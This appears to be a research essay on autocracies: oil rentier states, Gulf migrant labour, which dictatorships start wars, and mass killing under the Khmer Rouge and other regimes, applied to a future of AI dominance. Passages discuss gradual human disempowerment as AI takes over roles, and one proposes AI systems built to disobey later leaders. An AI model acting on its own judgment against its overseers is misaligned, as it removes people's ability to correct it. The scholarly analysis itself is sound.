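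But Norway is an imperfect test of what happens when a state stops needing its people. Oil provides about 30% of its government's revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, so the Norwegian government still relies mostly on other taxes. Its politicians also need votes. Norway is good evidence that democratic institutions can survive an oil boom, but people in an autocracy don't have those institutions to protect them.

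### The people who do the work

Almost nine in ten residents of Qatar and the Emirates are foreigners, as are about two-thirds of those in Kuwait. They build towers, drive taxis and care for children. Under the *kafala* (sponsorship) system, a migrant's right to live in the country has traditionally depended on one employer, who could often stop him from changing jobs. Qatar has relaxed these rules, and in 2021 it introduced a basic minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month for all workers. Hardly any migrants can become citizens, and migrants who strike risk deportation.

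Gulf governments therefore need migrants' work much more than citizens' work, yet they treat citizens much better. The simple argument from need predicts the reverse. A builder from Nepal does essential work, but his employer can easily replace him. The government cannot send a Qatari clerk home, though he may do very little, and it has reason to worry about what he and his relatives might do if it impoverished them.

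Many migrants come to Qatar because they can earn more than at home, so they may be better off for coming even though they are treated worse than Qataris. They should still count when we judge the regime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that citizens are a tenth of the population and have lives worth 90, while migrants have lives worth 20. The average life in the country is then worth 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 20 = 27, whereas counting only citizens would give 90.

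A ruler can also change who counts as a citizen, so people whose comfort depends on citizenship are safe only as long as the government lets them keep it. Kuwait's emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024, and his government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AI could turn most countries into rentier states. In their account, governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people produce profits and taxes, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. AI that did nearly all work better and more cheaply than people would remove the first reason. Governments would live on taxes from AI companies, and money spent on schools or wages would bring no return. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with plentiful natural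 resources to do worse than others.

They expect this effect to be stronger than the resource curse. An oil state's wells may run dry, so it has some reason to prepare its people for other work. AI doesn't run out, and it keeps improving. It can also replace soldiers and officials, whereas oil revenue can only pay their salaries.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a similar process, in which human influence over governments, markets and culture declines as AI takes over people's roles in them, without any sudden seizure of power. Rulers with an automated security force would no longer have to worry about mutiny or refused orders, and AI surveillance might let them stop protests before they started.

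Rulers may lose influence too, even in the milder of the two scenarios for governments. In that scenario, politicians rely on AI systems to draft and interpret laws, until citizens and even the politicians themselves have little to do with the most important decisions. This outcome falls between the two futures that people usually compare, because each AI system might do what its operator asked and humans could still lose control of the whole. The leaders of an autocracy with AI dominance might drift in this direction without noticing, particularly if they liked having less work.

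### How far the analogy holds

Even the most oil-rich state depends on outsiders. It has to sell its oil to foreign buyers, who can impose sanctions. It often relies on foreign engineers, as Equatorial Guinea did when American companies developed its offshore fields. It also needs human guards. A ruler who doesn't trust his own people can hire foreigners, but they may leave or change sides.

A regime with AI dominance might need none of these people. Its machines could make the goods that an oil state has to import, maintain one another and guard the palace. AI-rich states cannot yet do all this, and the Gulf monarchies now building large data centres rely on imported chips. But under AI dominance, by definition, foreigners can no longer resist the regime effectively, so threatening to cut off its supplies would no longer work. Even Obiang had to keep some outsiders happy, so the comparison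 with oil states understates the danger of AI dominance in this respect.

AI may also end the fear that made Qaboos generous. Drago and Laine discuss Eibl and Hertog's findings and doubt that threats of revolt will protect people from an autocracy with advanced AI. A government could detect nearly every plot, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. They add that a ruler who has bought off his people can always go back to repressing them. Eibl and Hertog are more hopeful on this last point because welfare programmes tend to persist. But one reason they give is that cuts would give the opposition a cause, which would not deter a ruler whom no opposition could hurt.

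Both AI arguments depend on technology advancing far enough to make people nearly useless. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled when it could do 90% of jobs, the people doing the remaining 10% might have a great deal of bargaining power, since the whole economy would depend on them. Their bargaining power would be much weaker if nearly anyone could do those jobs, as it is for migrant workers in the Gulf.

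AI dominance would also remove the competitive pressure that makes both arguments bleak. Drago and Laine say a country that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect military and economic competition to push governments to replace people with AI. A dominant state has no serious rivals, so it could support its people without endangering itself.

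The regime could probably afford to support its citizens. Giving every person on Earth $20,000 a year would cost about $160 trillion, more than the roughly $110 trillion the world now produces annually. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, the same payments would take about 1.5% of output. A ruler who cared even slightly about other people might pay that, but one with the limitless ambitions Olson described might refuse.

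AI dominance would probably make autocracies differ from one another more than oil states do today, so the prediction that AI will make every autocracy like Equatorial Guinea is too strong. Oil rulers loot partly because they cannot keep money they spend on the public, and because educated subjects are dangerous. Both reasons would weaken under AI dominance, but so would the reasons for treating people well. How rulers treat people would then depend more on what the rulers themselves want.

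Norway's history suggests that institutions do the most good if they exist before the money arrives. An autocracy could try something similar while it still needed its people, for example by instructing its AI systems to pay every citizen a share of national income and to disobey any later leader who tried to stop the payments. Olson's rulers could never bind themselves this way, because no court could overrule them. But the party or leader giving the instruction would have to want to give up that power, and would have less need to offer the deal as AI improved.

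## Which dictatorships start wars

A government that makes life better for its own people may still attack other countries. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's remaining political prisoners, but in 1956 he sent tanks into Hungary to crush an uprising. A dictator who wants something from foreigners has two main reasons to hold back. The foreigners may be able to fight him off, and people at home may punish him if the war goes badly. AI dominance would remove the first reason, so it matters how much fear of punishment at home has restrained dictators so far, and whether that restraint would last.

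### Leaders who pay for defeat

Suppose a dictator is thinking of invading a neighbour. He has a probability p of winning, and victory would be worth B to him. The fighting will cost him C whoever wins, and if he loses he will also suffer a personal loss L, such as his job or his life. War is attractive to him if

pB − C − (1 − p)L > 0

If p = 0.6, B = 10 and C = 3 (all invented numbers), the decision depends on L. For a boss, a civilian whom nobody can remove, L might be only 2. His sum is 6 − 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, so he invades. For the leader of a party machine, whose colleagues would remove him after a defeat, L might be 20. His sum is 6 − 3 − 8 = −5, so he does not invade, although he wants the same territory and has the same army.

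Weeks built *Strongmen and Straw Men* around this idea, but she also thinks leaders differ in how they see war. Military officers tend to see force as a normal way to settle disputes, so a junta should be more warlike than a machine even though its members can remove their leader. Rulers who escape all restraint also tend to be people who like using force. She therefore expected strongmen (unrestrained military rulers) to start the most conflicts, followed closely by bosses, then juntas, with machines starting the fewest.

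She tested this on the decades after the Second World War. For each ordered pair of countries in each year, her data record how the first country was governed and whether it started a militarized interstate dispute with the second, meaning a threat, display or use of military force. Machines were no more likely than democracies to start one, while juntas, bosses and strongmen were all significantly more likely to. In her later book, she found that machines also won their wars about as often as democracies did, while bosses and strongmen lost more often but usually stayed in power. Saddam Hussein, for example, ruled Iraq for another twelve years after an American-led coalition drove his army out of Kuwait in 1991.

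Earlier studies had found similar patterns. *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Peceny and Butler 2004) cites evidence that single-party regimes are somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies and that personalist dictatorships are more prone to conflict. In 2002, Peceny and two other co-authors had found that disputes were especially common between democracies and personalist dictators, but democracies might have started those disputes with dictators they disliked. In a 2003 reply, Reiter and Stam separated the challenger from the target and found that personalist dictators were more likely to challenge democracies than democracies were to challenge them.

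Khrushchev, who led a machine regime, put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962 and had to withdraw them. Two years later his colleagues removed him, and Cuba was among their complaints. The threat of punishment was real, but it had not stopped him from bringing the world close to nuclear war.

The threat of punishment may sometimes even cause wars. Goemans, one of the reviewers in the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, argues that a leader who is about to lose power anyway may fight because a victory could save him. Suppose he has a 20% chance of staying in power if he keeps the peace and a 40% chance of winning a war, and that he would stay in power only if he won. War then doubles his chance of staying in power, and the punishment for losing hardly deters him because he expects to suffer it anyway. A leader with a 95% chance of staying in power in peacetime would cut that chance to 40% by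 fighting the same war.

Weeks and Goemans disagree about whether this happened in Argentina, whose junta invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. Weeks doubts that the junta's leader, General Galtieri, feared punishment, because few of his recent predecessors had been punished. Goemans replies that about 38% of the South American leaders who left office between 1945 and 1982 did so irregularly, and that about three-quarters of those were severely punished, usually by exile. He also cites accounts in which the navy's commander, Admiral Anaya, had supported Galtieri's rise on condition that he take the islands. If those accounts are right, Galtieri had to answer to a colleague who wanted the war.

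Japan's civilian leaders had the same difficulty on a larger scale. Downes, another of the reviewers, points out that under the 1889 constitution the army could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister. In 1931 the Japanese army in Manchuria started a war there against the prime minister's orders. So colleagues who can remove a leader restrain him only if they want peace, or at least want to avoid losing, and if his survival depends on how the war goes.

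Weeks's results also leave out many autocracies. According to figures from the reviewer Weisiger, Weeks's four types cover about 2,050 country-years (one country for one year each), while new, unstable and unclassified autocracies account for about 2,900. Her evidence that juntas do badly in war is especially thin, since it comes from only eight wars, four of which Japan fought.

### Soldiers and contested borders

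Two other teams also concluded that military rulers are dangerous, but for different reasons. Lai and Slater argued in 2006 that military governments have no party to organise support for them, so they start conflicts abroad to rally people at home. They expected both juntas and strongmen to be more aggressive than civilian regimes, whether or not anyone could restrain the leader. Debs and Goemans argued in 2010 that military rulers and kings are more likely than civilian dictators to end up dead or in prison after losing power, so they cling to office more desperately and find it harder to make concessions that might keep the peace.

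Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, suspected that a country's surroundings caused the belligerence that all three explanations attributed to military rule. A country whose neighbours want its land builds a large army, which can more easily seize power. Such a country also gets into more disputes, whoever governs it. Pakistan, for example, would have had disputes with India even if no general had ever ruled it.

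He first checked whether juntas appear in dangerous places. They were two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with a territorial rivalry as in countries with no rivalry, depending on how he measured rivalry. He found no such pattern for the other types of autocracy.

He then estimated how often each type started disputes between 1946 and 2000, using nearly 850,000 observations of the kind Weeks used. The table shows his estimates converted into odds relative to a democracy. Because disputes are rare, a figure of 2 means that a regime is roughly twice as likely as a democracy to start one with a given country in a given year.

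| | Ignoring rivalries | Allowing for territorial rivalries | Also giving each pair of countries its own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Machine | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Monarchy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the first column, juntas are about 46% more likely than machines to start a dispute, a statistically significant difference in the same direction as Weeks found. When Kim controls for territorial rivalries, the difference shrinks to about 26% and is no longer significant, although he describes the association as disappearing.

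The bigger change comes from giving each pair of countries its own baseline, which accounts for pairs like India and Pakistan that can have many disputes for reasons outside the model. Machines then have a slightly higher estimate than juntas, even before Kim allows for rivalries. When he treats the state that wanted to change the status quo as the one that started the dispute, instead of the state that moved first, machines start significantly more disputes than juntas.

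This finding is not conclusive, partly because one of Kim's measures counts two countries as rivals once they have had at least three disputes over the same issues. If a junta starts those disputes, controlling for rivalry hides some of the junta's own aggression. Kim recognises that military rulers may begin rivalries to strengthen their position, but leaves this for others to study.

Kim's machines are also a more mixed group than Weeks's. They include hybrids of party and personal rule, and the dataset he uses classifies whole regimes instead of individual leaders. Mao's China therefore probably counts as a machine in his data, whereas Weeks treats Mao as a boss. These differences could explain why Kim's machines are more warlike than democracies and hers are not.

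In all of Kim's models, though, bosses start the most disputes and monarchies the fewest. He estimates that a boss is about three times as likely as a democracy to start one, and about six times as likely as a monarchy. The difference appears mainly in disputes that are not about territory, which suggests that it isn't just because bosses have more hostile neighbours.

The peacefulness of monarchies is surprising if kings fear losing power as much as Debs and Goemans suggest. Kim's explanation is that members of royal families share power through councils and so restrain one another. But many monarchies in this period were small states that relied on British or American protection. The data also end in 2000, before Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates began bombing Yemen in 2015.

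Siverson and Johnson (2016), in *Trigger-happy?*, defended the older view by measuring how quickly leaders start their first dispute after taking office. Galtieri, for example, had led Argentina for less than four months when it invaded the Falklands. Across three classifications of autocracies, military leaders generally started disputes sooner than others, and strongmen were the quickest. Civilian autocrats showed no significant tendency to start disputes early. Kim's objection could apply here too, since a general who takes over a country with a contested border may inherit a dispute that is about to start.

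Siverson and Johnson also found that researchers often disagree about which governments are juntas. Where Weeks's data overlap with Lai and Slater's, Weeks counts 105 junta leaders and Lai and Slater count 50, but only 16 are on both lists. Results that hold under several classifications deserve more trust than the exact ranking in any one study.

The data on disputes are a further problem. Kim cites a complaint by Downes and Sechser that the standard dataset includes many minor incidents that no leader authorised, so a patrol boat's captain might add a dispute to his country's record. The dataset also records which state made the first military move, but that state may have expected an attack. Kim's main findings held when he repeated his tests using only disputes in which a state used force, and again using a separate list of international crises.

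There is fairly good evidence that unrestrained civilian dictators start more conflicts than other rulers. There is weaker evidence that civilian dictatorships with restrained leaders are as peaceful as democracies. It is doubtful whether military dictators are more warlike than civilian ones once we account for where they rule.

### Oil and revolution

These categories leave out what a regime wants and how much money it has. The political scientist Jeff Colgan studied how both affect war by looking at petrostates, which he defines as countries whose net oil exports are worth at least 10% of GDP. He found that petrostates with revolutionary governments got into far more disputes than comparable states, while other petrostates did not. Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Libya under Muammar Gaddafi are examples of revolutionary petrostates. Saudi Arabia, a petrostate without a revolutionary government,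 was cautious for decades.

Colgan argues that revolution and oil make each other more dangerous. Revolutions tend to bring risk-takers to power, because cautious people seldom try to overthrow a government, and some of these leaders want to change other countries as well as their own. Most revolutionary leaders have to worry that an expensive war will weaken their support at home, but those with oil revenue can pay for weapons and still keep important groups content. In the formula above, revolution selects for leaders with a high B, and oil lowers their L.

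Many revolutionaries become personalist dictators, so it is hard to tell whether revolution or personalist rule causes their aggression. Colgan and Weeks concluded in 2015 that revolutions do much of their lasting damage to peace by producing personalist rulers, so a revolutionary government whose leaders can still restrain one another should be less dangerous. In 1980, Iran and Iraq were both large petrostates with revolutionary pasts, and Saddam, who had purged his party the year before, was the one who invaded. But collective leadership didn't make Iran's clerics content with their borders. They called on Iraqis to overthrow Saddam, and in 1982, after recovering nearly all their own land, they carried the war into Iraq.

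Cullen Hendrix also found that oil exporters got into more disputes when oil was expensive, while high prices had no such effect on other countries. This supports the idea that money emboldens exporters, but it also means that the same government may be more threatening when oil is expensive than when it is cheap.

A revolutionary regime with AI dominance would have more money than any petrostate and less to fear from its own people. An oil exporter has to buy its weapons abroad and find men to use them. Libya had plenty of Soviet tanks in the 1980s and still lost a war to Chad, one of the poorest countries in the world. AI-run factories and weapons would remove both limits. Regimes like Gaddafi's are therefore better evidence of what revolutionaries would like to do with great power than of how much of it they could achieve.

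### China's record

China has not fought a major war since 1979, and people who doubt that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous often cite this record. Few great powers have done as well. The United States, a democracy, has fought several wars in the same period. But China had fought three significant wars in the thirty years before, and some of those wars fit the theories better than others.

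Mao ordered the first two. In October 1950 he sent troops into Korea as American-led forces approached the Chinese border, despite the doubts of several senior colleagues. In 1962 his army attacked Indian positions along the disputed Himalayan frontier, after India had spent months setting up posts there. China won, declared a ceasefire after a month and withdrew from most of the land it had taken in the east. Mao was a boss, so under Weeks's theory we would expect conflict during his rule. But in both cases he was at least partly responding to the movements of foreign troops, and he fought a more limited war in 1962 than one might expect from a ruler so reckless at home.

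China's invasion of Vietnam is harder to explain with the theory. China was already a machine in Weeks's terms when Deng Xiaoping sent more than 200,000 soldiers into Vietnam in February 1979 to punish it for overthrowing the Khmer Rouge, China's allies. Deng was careful in some ways, telling the Americans beforehand and withdrawing within a month. But it was a war of choice, the army performed badly, and thousands of Chinese soldiers died. Deng's colleagues did not remove him, and he remained China's most powerful politician for more than a decade.

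China has used force on a smaller scale since then. In 1988 its navy killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over a reef in the South China Sea. From 2013 it built artificial islands there, some with military runways. In 2016 an international tribunal found no legal basis for China's historic claims to resources in most of the sea. China rejected the ruling, and its coast guard has since rammed Philippine boats and fired water cannon at them. In 2020 a hand-to-hand fight on the Indian border killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese. China has held large military exercises around Taiwan, which it says it may take by force.

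China has also settled many disputes peacefully. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel counted 23 Chinese territorial disputes between 1949 and the mid-2000s, and found that China offered compromises in 17 and used force in six. He thinks its leaders compromised mainly when they faced unrest at home, especially in border regions, and wanted their neighbours' cooperation. This is reassuring about China today, but less so about a China with AI dominance, which could control its border regions without their help.

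In his introduction to the roundtable he and his colleagues published in January 2016, Reiter wrote that if China is a machine, it should generally be unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. He also thought that Russia would be less aggressive if its elite could restrain Vladimir Putin. Putin's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is what the theory predicts from a leader without such restraint. He planned it with a very small circle, badly misjudged how it would go, and stayed in power when it went wrong. Reiter's prediction about China applies only if Xi Jinping's colleagues can still remove him.

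Even if they can, machines' good record may come from countries that have little in common with China. More than 60% of the machine years in Weeks's data belong to communist states. But when Weisiger checked whether communist caution explained her result, his preliminary analysis suggested that the peaceful machines were mostly non-communist ones, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party, Kenya, Tanzania and Malaysia. None of these was a great power with a claim like China's to Taiwan, a rich island protected by the United States.

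The other country's regime may matter too. *Credible Autocracies* (Perry 2021) argues that strong ruling parties make agreements more reliable, because the party can hold a leader to his promises and outlast him. Perry found that two autocracies with strong parties were 44% less likely to have a dispute than a pair in which only one had a strong party. But a democracy and a strong-party autocracy were 61% more likely to have one than other pairs of a democracy and an autocracy. If these results hold, the restraint that Weeks found in machines may do little to prevent disputes between China and the democracies.

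Since 1979, the United States has also had the stronger navy and been likely to oppose a major Chinese attack on American allies, so we can't tell how much of China's restraint came from the party's caution and how much from American power. On the whole, China since Mao has used force selectively and preferred pressure short of war. This makes it a much less alarming candidate for AI dominance than Saddam's Iraq, but it doesn't show that China would be restrained if nobody could stop it.

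### When nobody can win against the regime

If the party-machine leader who decided not to invade had AI dominance, his chance of winning would be 0.99 and the fighting would take only 0.1 off his sum. He would still lose his job after a defeat, so L would still be 20. His sum would be 9.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 9.6, and he would invade. The boss's sum would be almost the same, at just under 9.8.

In this example, the machine's other leaders can still dismiss him, and they dislike losing as much as before. They have stopped restraining him because they were only ever guarding against defeat. So the machines' cautious record doesn't show that they would stay cautious under AI dominance, even if the committee keeps its power. The difference between regimes would then come mostly from B, what their leaders want.

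AI dominance might lead to fewer wars, since a country that is certain to lose has little reason to fight. Goemans notes that a war, unlike a dispute, takes two states to start. In March 1939, German troops occupied what was left of the Czech lands with almost no fighting, after Britain and France had made clear they would not defend the country and Hitler had threatened to bomb Prague. A dominant AI power could make demands of that kind everywhere. It might then fight very few wars, so the number of conflicts would no longer show how much it was taking from other people.

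AI dominance would also remove several causes of war. Mao may have felt he had to strike first in Korea, but a regime that no neighbour can threaten does not need to. If Kim is right that juntas fight mainly because their neighbours are hostile, they should become more peaceful once those neighbours are harmless. Lai and Slater, and Debs and Goemans, describe rulers who fight because their hold on power is weak, and AI could strengthen it. Galtieri, for example, would not have needed to invade the Falklands to keep power if nobody could have overthrown him.

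A dominant regime would therefore start fewer wars out of fear and would meet less resistance to its ambitions. This is reassuring about regimes that have fought mostly out of insecurity, but worrying about those that want to rule or convert foreigners. Bosses probably belong in the second group more often than other autocrats, since most of their extra disputes are not about contested land. This is hard to be confident about, because the data cover only rulers who had something to fear.

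A leader's colleagues may soon lose the power to dismiss him if AI that obeys only him replaces the soldiers and officials they rely on. The same change would free a civilian leader from generals who want war, because an army of intent-aligned AI would not start a war against its operator's orders. Japan's prime ministers had no such protection in 1931, when army officers invaded Manchuria without the government's approval. The change would make war less likely where the leader had been restraining his generals, and more likely where generals or colleagues had been restraining him.

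AI advisers might also help bosses make fewer mistakes. Bosses lose wars partly because their advisers are afraid to give them bad news. An AI adviser has no family for the ruler to threaten, so if he wanted accurate forecasts, it could tell him that an invasion would fail. Such a warning might have prevented Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Accurate forecasts would do less to restrain a ruler with AI dominance, because the correct forecast would usually be that he would win.

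Members of a ruling party could try to keep their veto over war by requiring several of them to authorise any attack, and building this rule into their military AI before it replaced their officers. But their predecessors opposed wars largely because they might lose them. A committee that faced no risk of defeat would use its veto only if it cared about the people on the other side.

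## Which dictatorships kill and torture on a large scale

A dictator's subjects have even less protection from him than his neighbours do. Between 80 million and 200 million people have died in mass killings since 1900, according to *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard 2022). Governments were responsible for most of these deaths, and many of the victims were their own subjects. But most dictators have never carried out mass killings, and those who have did so for varying reasons.

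Some rulers kill to keep power. In 1982, Hafez al-Assad's army shelled the Syrian city of Hama to end an Islamist uprising, and killed between 5,000 and 40,000 people. Others kill to remake society, because they want one without landlords, Jews or city people. A ruler may also want certain people to suffer, even if they pose no threat and he has already carried out his plans. These motives often occur together, but AI dominance would affect each one differently. A ruler with nobody to fear has less reason to kill for security, but he may still want to remake society or take revenge.

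### Democratic Kampuchea

Between April 1975 and January 1979, about a fifth of Cambodia's people died under the Khmer Rouge. Pol Pot and several of his colleagues had become communists as students in Paris around 1950. They came to believe that Cambodia could reach communism faster than any other country had by putting nearly everyone to work growing rice, which would pay for industry. Their 1976 plan called for an average harvest of three tonnes per hectare, roughly three times the previous yield. They also divided the population into "base people", peasants who had lived in Khmer Rouge territory before the victory, and "new people", who were everyone else, mainly from the towns.

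When Khmer Rouge soldiers entered Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975, they ordered all of its roughly two million inhabitants, including hospital patients, into the countryside. They said the Americans were about to bomb the city and people could go home in a few days. Thousands died on the roads. The leaders later said that the city was short of food and full of enemy agents. Phnom Penh had been living on rice flown in by the Americans, so the food shortage was real, but it did not require the Khmer Rouge to keep the city almost empty for nearly four years.

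Hunger, disease and overwork then killed more people than executions did. Local officials who could not grow three tonnes per hectare often reported that they had, and sent the government a share based on the false figure. Workers lived on watery rice gruel, and guards might execute anyone who gathered their own food. Survivors remember officials telling new people that keeping them was no gain and losing them was no loss.

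The leaders blamed these failures on traitors, whom Pol Pot compared to microbes inside the party. At Tuol Sleng, a former school in Phnom Penh, interrogators tortured prisoners until they confessed to working for the CIA, the KGB or Vietnam and named their accomplices. Most of the prisoners were party members, soldiers or their relatives. Historians know of only about a dozen survivors among the more than 12,000 people held there. Interrogations like these produce evidence of a conspiracy even if none exists. If each confession leads to two more arrests, one prisoner leads to more than a thousand after ten rounds. In 1978, the purges spread to the whole Eastern Zone, which bordered Vietnam. The regime killed at least tens of thousands of people there, and perhaps more than 100,000, for supposedly having Vietnamese minds.

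The historian Ben Kiernan estimated how many people in each group died.

| | Population in April 1975 | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Khmer | 2,000,000 | 500,000 | 25% |
| Rural Khmer, new people | 600,000 | 150,000 | 25% |
| Rural Khmer, base people | 4,500,000 | 675,000 | 15% |
| Chinese | 430,000 | 215,000 | 50% |
| Cham (a Muslim minority) | 250,000 | 90,000 | 36% |
| Vietnamese | 20,000 | 20,000 | 100% |
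| Upland minorities | 60,000 | 9,000 | 15% |
| Whole country, with smaller groups | 7,890,000 | 1,671,000 | 21% |

Nearly four in five of the dead were Khmer, like most of the leaders, but several minorities died at much higher rates. Most of the Chinese lived in towns, which explains part of their high death rate, but they died at twice the rate of urban Khmers. The Khmer Rouge banned the Cham's religion, forced many of them to eat pork, and killed villagers who rebelled. They expelled most of the country's Vietnamese in 1975 and later hunted down and killed nearly all who had stayed. In 2018, a UN-backed tribunal convicted two surviving leaders of genocide against the Vietnamese, and one of them of genocide against the Cham as well.

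Estimates of the Khmer Rouge death toll vary widely, partly because Cambodia's last census before the killing was in 1962. The historian Michael Vickery put the excess deaths at about 740,000, while the Vietnamese-backed government that followed the Khmer Rouge claimed more than three million. The demographer Patrick Heuveline simulated the population many times, varying his assumptions about births, deaths and migration. In 95% of the simulations, the toll was between 1.2 million and 2.8 million, or 13% to 30% of the population, with a median of 1.9 million. Experts working for the tribunal estimated 1.75 million to 2.2 million deaths, of which about 800,000 were violent.

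The leaders carried out the purges because they feared Vietnam and rivals inside the party, and they emptied the cities and imposed forced labour to build a new society. It is harder to show that they wanted suffering for its own sake. A surviving notebook from Tuol Sleng contains a reminder to interrogators that torture was meant to get answers and should not be done for fun. Executioners usually killed prisoners with a blow to the head, to save bullets. But in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues argue that torture at Tuol Sleng, as in Nazi, Soviet and Maoist camps, was more intense than these practical purposes required. They suspect that its organisers also thought the victims deserved it.

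Communism alone doesn't explain what happened. The communists who took over South Vietnam and Laos in the same year sent hundreds of thousands of people to re-education camps, where many died, but they did not empty the cities or kill on a comparable scale. The political scientist Benjamin Valentino has pointed out that most communist regimes never committed mass killings.

### Threats and ideologies

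Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, asked why some political crises lead to mass murder and others do not. Of 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, she compared the 35 that led to genocide or politicide (the mass murder of people for their politics) with the 91 that did not. Comparing crises with one another is a better test than comparing Rwanda with Switzerland, where the main difference would be that Rwanda was at war.

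Her model had six risk factors: severe upheaval, an earlier genocide, autocracy, a ruling elite from an ethnic minority, little foreign trade, and an exclusionary ideology. She defined an exclusionary ideology as a belief system with an overriding purpose that justifies persecuting or eliminating certain kinds of people. She estimated that it multiplied the odds of mass murder by about 2.5, and that autocracy multiplied them by about 3.5. Of the crises she studied, 28% led to mass murder. From that base rate, multiplying the odds by 2.5 raises the chance to 49%. So an exclusionary ideology is a serious warning sign, but many regimes that had one did not commit mass murder. The true effect could be smaller, because it is easier to call an ideology exclusionary when you already know that the regime committed mass murder.

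In *New Lessons Learned?*, Hazlett (2011) tested Harff's model on more than ten further years of data and found that it needed adjustments to produce usable forecasts. His adjusted version cast doubt on two of her warning signs, an earlier genocide and the ethnic character of the elite. *Why Genocide Occurs* (2016), which compares 139 cases to find sets of conditions that were enough for genocide, gives ethnicity a larger role, but only in combination with other conditions. One such set was an autocracy in which the elite's ethnicity was politically important, together with either an exclusionary ideology or political upheaval. If this is right, an exclusionary ideology can be enough for genocide in such an autocracy even without a crisis. AI dominance would probably spare a regime from most crises without changing its ideology, so the risk of genocide could remain.

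Many mass killings have had little to do with a vision of society. In 2004, Valentino and two co-authors studied all 147 wars between 1945 and 2000, defining mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. Mass killing was much more likely in guerrilla wars, especially when the guerrillas had strong civilian support or seriously threatened the government. Guerrillas depend on villagers for food, shelter and information, so an army that cannot find the guerrillas may attack the villagers instead. Guatemala's army did this in the early 1980s, when it destroyed hundreds of Maya villages. Racism made the killing easier, but the generals wanted to win the war and had no plan for a new kind of society.

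Governments also kill people who threaten them but have no army. Perkoski and Chenoweth (2018), in *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings*, used a much lower threshold for mass killings, 1,000 civilian deaths, and found them in just under half of popular uprisings with maximal aims, such as overthrowing the government. The risk depended heavily on how people resisted.

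Revolutionaries nevertheless seem to be more dangerous than other rulers. Kim, who had earlier re-examined military regimes, studied genocide and politicide between 1955 and 2004 in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (2018), and found that revolutionary leaders were more likely than other leaders to start them. Like Colgan, he thinks that such leaders take more risks, and he argues that they are more committed to transforming society and readier to see violence as appropriate and effective. They also tend to command disciplined and loyal organisations, built during the revolution, which will carry out killings that an ordinary army might refuse. An army of intent-aligned AI would give any dictator an organisation like that. Revolutionaries would still differ from other dictators in what they want and how much they are willing to risk for it.

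Limits on a leader's power seem to reduce the danger of mass killing. Gates and Aydin (2008) report in *From Repression to Genocide* that, in their earlier study, such limits were particularly effective at preventing it, whereas mass political participation on its own made governments more likely to target civilians. Cambodia supports this only in part. Pol Pot killed most of the colleagues who might have restrained him, but the Khmer Rouge had emptied the cities before those purges.

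It is often impossible to say whether a regime killed for security or for ideology. Leader Maynard calls mass killing "radicalized security politics" and argues that ideologies lead to killing largely by convincing people that the victims are a deadly threat. In *Democidal Thinking*, Saucier and Akers (2018) likewise found that the oversimplified beliefs in mass killers' rhetoric all tend towards blaming an out-group. The Nazis claimed to be defending Germany from Jews, who had no army and made up less than 1% of its population. If a regime's fears come from its doctrine, making the regime safer may not reduce them.

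### Fanaticism and the worst atrocities

Althaus and colleagues argue that ideological fanaticism drives most of the worst killing. A fanatic is absolutely certain of his beliefs, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and will use any means necessary, including extreme violence. Each trait is a matter of degree, and the worst danger requires high levels of all three. A Nazi who was less than certain might change his mind, and someone full of hatred who rejected violence would harm few people. Martin Luther King Jr. had strong convictions that were radical for his time, but he was not a fanatic, because he was open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

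They collected 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and 266 million in total. The ten worst killed 181 million, or 68% of the total, and they consider fanaticism a major cause of eight of them. Of the other two, they attribute the First World War mainly to competition between great powers and King Leopold II's rule in the Congo mainly to greed. Cambodia was far too small a country to be among the ten.

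They then classified the events with more than 500,000 deaths each by motive and by the type of regime responsible. These events account for 253 million deaths.

| | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **By regime** | | |
| Totalitarian | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian | 76 million | 30% |
| Democratic | | less than 3% |
| **By motive** | | |
| Fanatical | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical | 40 million | 16% |

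Non-state groups caused the remaining deaths in the upper half of the table. About 15% of deaths fall in neither category of motive, presumably because the motives were mixed or unclear. Of the 174 million deaths caused by fanatics, 138 million occurred under totalitarian regimes. Althaus and colleagues think that fanatics create totalitarian states more often than the reverse, because fanatics cannot give equal rights to people they want to exterminate. Hitler published his racial theories eight years before he took power, and Lenin was calling for a war of extermination in 1906.

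The percentages measure responsibility for past deaths, not how likely a fanatical regime is to kill. To estimate that likelihood, we would also have to count the fanatical regimes that killed few people. The figures also depend on a handful of rulers. The Second World War, Stalin's Soviet Union, Mao's China and the Taiping Rebellion (a holy war led by a self-proclaimed messiah in nineteenth-century China) together account for more than 100 million deaths.

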